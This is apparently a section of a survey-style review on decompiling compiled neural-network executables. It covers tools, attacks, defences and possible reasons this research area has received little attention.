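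Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, found that DNN executables are more fragile because the network's structure is part of the code. In 16 executables from TVM and Glow, they found an average of 16,599 bits per executable that could each ruin the network's output if flipped. In their tests on real memory chips, flipping an average of 1.4 bits reduced a classifier to random guessing. Quantised models, which had resisted the earlier attacks better, were also vulnerable.

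The attacker in this study runs a program on the same machine as the victim and knows the network's structure but not its weights. Networks with the same structure share many weak points, even when their weights differ. The attacker cannot read the victim's files, and so cannot use a decompiler to learn the structure, but many structures are public, and side channels can reveal others.

Chen and colleagues explain that it is hard to automate a search for useful bits in the code of ordinary programs because the programs are complex. A classifier is simple to test, because anyone with a similar model can change a bit and measure the accuracy again.

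Largely the same group later developed a defence, described in *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary integrity check is part of the program, so one changed bit can disable it. BitShield checks for abnormal behaviour inside the network and uses a checksum of the code as a key in that check, so tampering with the code also disrupts the check. It stopped 97.51% of attacks on average and added 2.47% to the running time. BitShield requires no retraining, but it must be added during compilation, so an owner who has only an old executable would need to decompile the network and recompile it.

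## Why compiled models have received little attention

Since 2022, researchers have published about two new model decompilers a year, which is little compared with the research on ordinary decompilers or on other ways of stealing models. Security researchers are aware of the subject, though, since several of the papers appeared at leading conferences. Most explanations for the small output are inferences, because nobody appears to have studied the question directly.

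### The size of the field

Little work has been published on DNN executables. Besides the tools and attacks already described, it includes DeepCache, a 2024 attack covered in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, the 2026 review by Huang, Zheng and colleagues. The attacker's program fills the processor's cache with its own data, lets the compiled network run, and then times reading the data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the network used. Compilers arrange an operator's loops to suit the cache, so the pattern of cache use reveals the operator's type and settings.

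| Year | Decompilers | Other work on DNN executables |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | NNReverse, DnD | |
| 2023 | BTD, LibSteal | Bit flips in compiled code |
| 2024 | REDLC, the tool by Shi and colleagues | DeepCache, the timing attack on TVM models |
| 2025 | NeuroScope, NeuroDeX | NeuroShield, BitShield |
| 2026 | | Obfuscation of floating-point code |

The list may be incomplete, since even specialists miss some of the tools. For example, Li and colleagues compare NeuroDeX with five earlier decompilers but leave out NNReverse and REDLC.

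Two universities account for half of the 14 entries. Researchers at Purdue University built DnD, NeuroScope and NeuroShield. The group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that built BTD also produced DeepCache, BitShield and the study of bit flips. Without the work of these two groups, little would remain beyond a few tools with narrower aims or weaker evidence.

Whether this counts as neglect depends on the comparison. The seven language-model tools for ordinary decompilation mentioned earlier represent only one recent approach, yet there are nearly as many of them as there are decompilers for compiled models. Research on protecting models that run on devices has also grown faster. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected one paper on that subject from 2019 and 14 from 2024, while the number of new model decompilers stayed at two a year from 2022 to 2025.

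Nobody seems to have counted the products that contain DNN executables, although that number would be the most useful comparison. The large surveys of phone apps cannot provide it because their main tool, ModelXRay, finds models by looking for the file extensions and keywords of known machine-learning frameworks, as Huang, Zheng and colleagues explain. A network compiled to machine code need not contain either, so the surveys probably miss many compiled models. The lack of a count may hold the field back, because a researcher who wants to show that decompilation matters has no figure to cite like those for unprotected model files.

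Several groups began working on the problem at almost the same time. The developers of BTD and DnD worked in parallel, and NNReverse came out in the same year as DnD. DnD, BTD and NeuroScope all appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium, one of the most selective conferences in the field. Liu and colleagues also presented BTD at Black Hat, a large conference for working security specialists. By 2023, both academics and practitioners had had a good chance to hear about model decompilers, yet few of them took up the subject.

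### What three independent reviews left out

Papers that present a new tool are weak evidence that a subject has been neglected, because their authors need to show that earlier work left a gap. Li and colleagues, for example, write that "all previous works overlook" quantised models. Liu and colleagues had considered the operators for quantised models and set them aside as rare, which was a debatable choice rather than an oversight. Reviews make similar claims. Tsiatsikas and colleagues, in May 2026, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues, in July, each called their own work the first comprehensive treatment of its subject. Both may be right, because they drew the boundaries differently, but whether work is "first" or "overlooked" depends on how an author defines the area.

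The reviews are more useful for what they include. None of the three below comes from a group with a decompiler to promote, and all of them cover attacks on models stored on users' devices:

| Review | Attacks listed | Decompilers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nayan and colleagues, 2024 | 25 ways of extracting models | None |
| Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 2026 | 17 attacks of all kinds | REDLC |
| Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 10 ways of stealing models | REDLC |

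None of them lists DnD or BTD, the two best-known tools. This is the strongest independent evidence that researchers in neighbouring areas do not know about the work, although there are other reasons for part of the omission.

Nayan and colleagues focused on Android apps and Arm devices. That focus would exclude BTD, which handles only x86 programs, but not DnD, which was tested on an Arm circuit board. They also included query attacks designed for cloud services, reasoning that these would work on devices too. Their review appeared in 2024 at USENIX Security, which had published DnD and BTD in the two previous years. They use "decompiling" to mean unpacking an app to find its files. For "decompiling techniques", they cite an article on how colloidal particles assemble themselves, presumably by mistake.

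Tsiatsikas and colleagues probably gave compiled models little attention because of their search terms. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Scopus, a database of academic papers, for at least one of five phrases: "on-device inference", "edge inference", "on-device model", "mobile AI" or "TinyML". The search returned 260 papers, of which they kept 61. It would have missed a paper about "compilers" and "executables" that used none of the five phrases. Two of the 17 attacks they kept, REDLC and the timing attack, do concern models compiled with TVM, which is a respectable share for such a small field.

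The omission is harder to explain in the review by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, who cite DeepCache but not BTD, although largely the same people produced both. It also affects how readers will judge CustomDLCoder, a defence the review describes. CustomDLCoder replaces a model's file with generated C or C++ code, which the developer compiles into the app, so a thief finds no model file to copy. How well this works depends on how hard it is to recover a network from machine code, which DnD, BTD and NeuroDeX were built to test. Huang, Zheng and colleagues do point out that a disguised model must still compute the right answers, and that running it exposes information from which an attacker can rebuild the original. But a developer who read only this review would not learn that several tools already exploit this weakness in other compiled models.

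CustomDLCoder might still resist the existing decompilers for a while, since its code comes from neither TVM nor Glow and they would need adapting.

### Easier ways to obtain a model

Compiled models have probably received little attention because attackers and researchers rarely need a decompiler. If an app contains a readable model file, copying it takes almost no work and gives a better result than the best decompiler could.

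Nayan and colleagues provide the best evidence that such files remain common. In the collection of Android apps described earlier, ModelXRay found about 16,500 models, about 3,000 of them distinct. The share without protection rose between 2020 and 2023, even though more defences had become available.

An attacker can also fool a network without having the model file. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers modified apps to record the model's inputs and outputs, then trained a substitute on these records. Adversarial examples prepared on the substitute succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten real apps. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to fool the network.

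Huang, Zheng and colleagues object that stealing models from devices is "far from trivial", because developers may use their own encryption and frameworks. Tests by Nayan and colleagues support this. They used ModelXtractor, which Sun and colleagues built to copy decrypted models out of memory. Only 27 distinct models in their collection were both encrypted and in a format the tool could handle. They tried ten of these, chosen at random, and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps blocked the tool or never started their machine-learning function, and others required a local phone number or bank account. The tool also had trouble locating the start and end of a model in memory.

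This objection weakens the claim that models are easy to take, but it gives little reason to use a decompiler, which cannot decrypt an encrypted file. Decompilation becomes necessary when the device holds no model file, as with a network compiled into a microcontroller's firmware, or when the developer has turned the model into code, as CustomDLCoder does. Little of the research on phone apps applies to microcontrollers. Easy access therefore explains why people who study phones have shown no interest in decompilers, but it doesn't explain well why there are so few studies of firmware.

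The link between easy access and the shortage of decompilers is also an inference. Nayan and colleagues document that many files are unprotected, but they do not say that this discouraged anyone from studying compiled models.

### The age of the compilers

The papers that introduced TVM and Glow both date from 2018, so research on decompiling their output could not have started much earlier. Other ways of obtaining a model had a head start. The dates below for the first three come from Nayan and colleagues:

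| Way of obtaining a model | Early published example |
|---|---|
| Queries to a prediction service | 2016 |
| Side channels | 2018 |
| Model files in phone apps | 2019 |
| Decompiling a DNN executable | 2022 |

Research on query attacks began three to six years before research on decompilation, which accounts for some of the difference in the number of papers, especially in reviews that cover the whole period. This head start does not explain why the rate at which new decompilers appear has stayed flat since 2022. Query attacks were an established research area within six years, while decompilation research still depends heavily on two groups after four years.

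A related explanation is that compilers change too quickly for anyone to keep a decompiler working. Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence for this. They retrained BTD's operator classifier separately for each compiler version, and each classifier performed poorly on the other versions. A group that relied on this method would have to collect new examples and retrain after every significant release. Nayan and colleagues found a similar problem in model extraction generally. They had the most trouble reproducing projects released more than five years earlier, often because old software packages or hardware were no longer available.

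But the effect of compiler changes depends on the method. NeuroDeX has no classifier to retrain, and it relies on tensor shape checks that Li and colleagues found in both historical and recent versions of TVM. Liu and colleagues had also found that few changes to TVM affected the code it generates for ordinary processors. The archiving of Glow creates a different problem, because a tool can keep working on a compiler that fewer and fewer products use.

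Neural network compilers are recent, which explains well why the field started late. Their frequent changes are a weaker explanation for why it stayed small, since a new optimisation that breaks an old tool can also prompt new research.

### Missing tools for other chips

Liu and colleagues gave the lack of tools as one reason for limiting BTD to CPUs.

The shortage of tools explains gaps within the field better than it explains the field's small size. Analysts have had good disassemblers for x86 and Arm processors for decades, and Helium recovered formulas from optimised x86 code in 2015. Anyone who wanted to study DNN executables on those processors could have started as soon as the compilers appeared. The shortage may have put off researchers interested mainly in large models on graphics processors, but there is no direct evidence that it did. If it did, decompilers for graphics processors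 should appear within a few years, now that there are new tools for NVIDIA's machine code, most of them from 2026.

### The pull of query and side-channel attacks

Of the 25 extraction attacks that Nayan and colleagues list, 14 use side channels or intercepted data and seven use queries. The remaining four take files from apps, and two of those also search the app's memory. So researchers gave side-channel, interception and query attacks more attention, at least in this collection. The proportions are different in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, where only two of the 17 attacks use side channels and adversarial examples form the largest group.

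These counts describe where the effort went without explaining it. Practical usefulness does not seem to be the reason. To measure what they call the gap between research and practice, Nayan and colleagues looked for each project's code and gave two graduate students in cybersecurity up to a week to make it work. They found public code for ten of the 25 attacks and reproduced eight. They then tried some of the working tools on models from real apps:

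- DeepSniffer, which infers a network's layers from memory traffic, gave the published results on its own examples but failed on the real models because their log files were incompatible.
- DeepSteal, which recovers weights by causing errors in memory, ran on only four types of hardware, all outdated.
- ML-Doctor, a collection of query attacks, could not load any of the eight real models that were in its format. On its original test models, it reached an accuracy of 92% to 94%.

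Nayan and colleagues did not test a decompiler, so their results allow no direct comparison. BTD would have done well on reproducibility, since the conference's reviewers had already reproduced its results.

Convenience is a likelier reason for the popularity of query attacks. A researcher can train a target network, send it inputs and train a copy, all in PyTorch on one machine, without having to reverse engineer a binary or find a device. This too is an inference, but it fits the results for ML-Doctor, which worked well in the laboratory but not at all on models from apps.

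*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on whether the conditions for query attacks exist in practice. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, recruiting them between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and 201 people answered all of them. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack, including stealing a model by querying it.

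For 35.3% of respondents, an outsider could send inputs and see the outputs, which are the basic conditions for model stealing. That is a good reason to study query attacks, but the attacks' query counts were less realistic. The table compares the number of queries that 40 published attacks needed with the number that respondents allowed. On that question, 19.1% of respondents gave no answer.

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
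|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | | 15.6% |

Of the 40 attacks, 25 need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of respondents set a limit in that range. In practice, access tends to be either unlimited, which makes every attack in the table possible, or limited to fewer than 100 queries, which rules out most of them.

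Query limits do not matter to an attacker who has the program. But a company that does not let outsiders query its model may well also keep the program on its own servers.

### The mix of skills

Building BTD required knowledge of disassembly, taint analysis and symbolic execution, as well as of convolutions, memory layouts and PyTorch. Few people are trained in both binary analysis and deep learning, which would explain why the same names recur in the table at the start of this section. None of the three reviews includes this explanation, and the evidence for it is circumstantial.

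The need for rare skills may not be the decisive explanation, for two reasons. The first is that published side-channel attacks outnumber model decompilers, even though recovering weights from a chip's electromagnetic radiation also requires an unusual combination of skills, along with laboratory equipment. Researchers evidently acquire such skills, or find collaborators who have them, when a subject seems worth the trouble.

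The other is that people have moved into the field from research on phone apps. Guozhu Meng, who helped develop NeuroDeX, had earlier worked on AdvDroid, which copies models from the memory of running Android apps. Fengyuan Xu and Xiaopeng Ke, who worked on REDLC, also helped build TIM, which rebuilds models found in apps so that they can compute gradients. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe both app tools. For someone who already knows how to extract a model file from an app, recovering a model when there is no file to extract is a natural next problem.

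The skills needed have also changed. NeuroDeX relies on ready-made tools for much of what BTD's developers had to write themselves, so newcomers now have less to build. If a lack of expertise was the main obstacle, more groups should start studying compiled models.

### Commercial demand

Companies may have little use for model decompilers. The survey by Grosse and colleagues seems at first to support this: 75.5% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their model, 7.7% said the model was public, and only 4.1% reported giving outsiders the access needed for a white-box attack. If most companies keep their models to themselves, few have reason to worry about decompilation.

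However, the results do not separate models on servers from models inside products, or model files from DNN executables. Engineers at a company that sells a camera with a compiled network in its firmware might answer that outsiders cannot access the model, because they believe that compiling has hidden it, even though an attacker could recover it with a decompiler. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents could report only the channels they knew about, and that the real threat may be greater. The survey is therefore good evidence of what practitioners believe about access, but weaker evidence of what an attacker with the product could obtain. The sample also leans towards Europe and North America, whereas much consumer electronics comes from Asia.

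The evidence of demand for protection is clearer. Nayan and colleagues list seven defences for models in app packages, and industry maintains six of them. These include Samsung's encryption tool and two programs that turn a model into program code, Xiaomi's MACE and the open-source m2cgen. Nayan and colleagues know of no industrial defence against side-channel attacks. Developers therefore seem to worry most about the simplest kind of theft, and some already treat conversion to code as a remedy. That would give them a commercial reason to pay for tests with decompilers, though there is no public sign that they do.

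Demand for constructive uses of decompilation is probably small. A company that has lost its original model file can often train a new network, and may prefer to, because better architectures will have appeared since. Decompiling the old executable makes most sense when the training data is also lost, or when a regulator has approved that exact model and any replacement would need new approval. Such cases must exist, but they are unlikely to support a product like IDA Pro, which analysts buy because they encounter unfamiliar software every day.

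The public record may understate the demand, however. A firm that takes apart a competitor's device, or an intelligence agency that examines foreign equipment, has good reason to keep its tools and results secret. Ghidra was an internal tool of the National Security Agency for years before its release.
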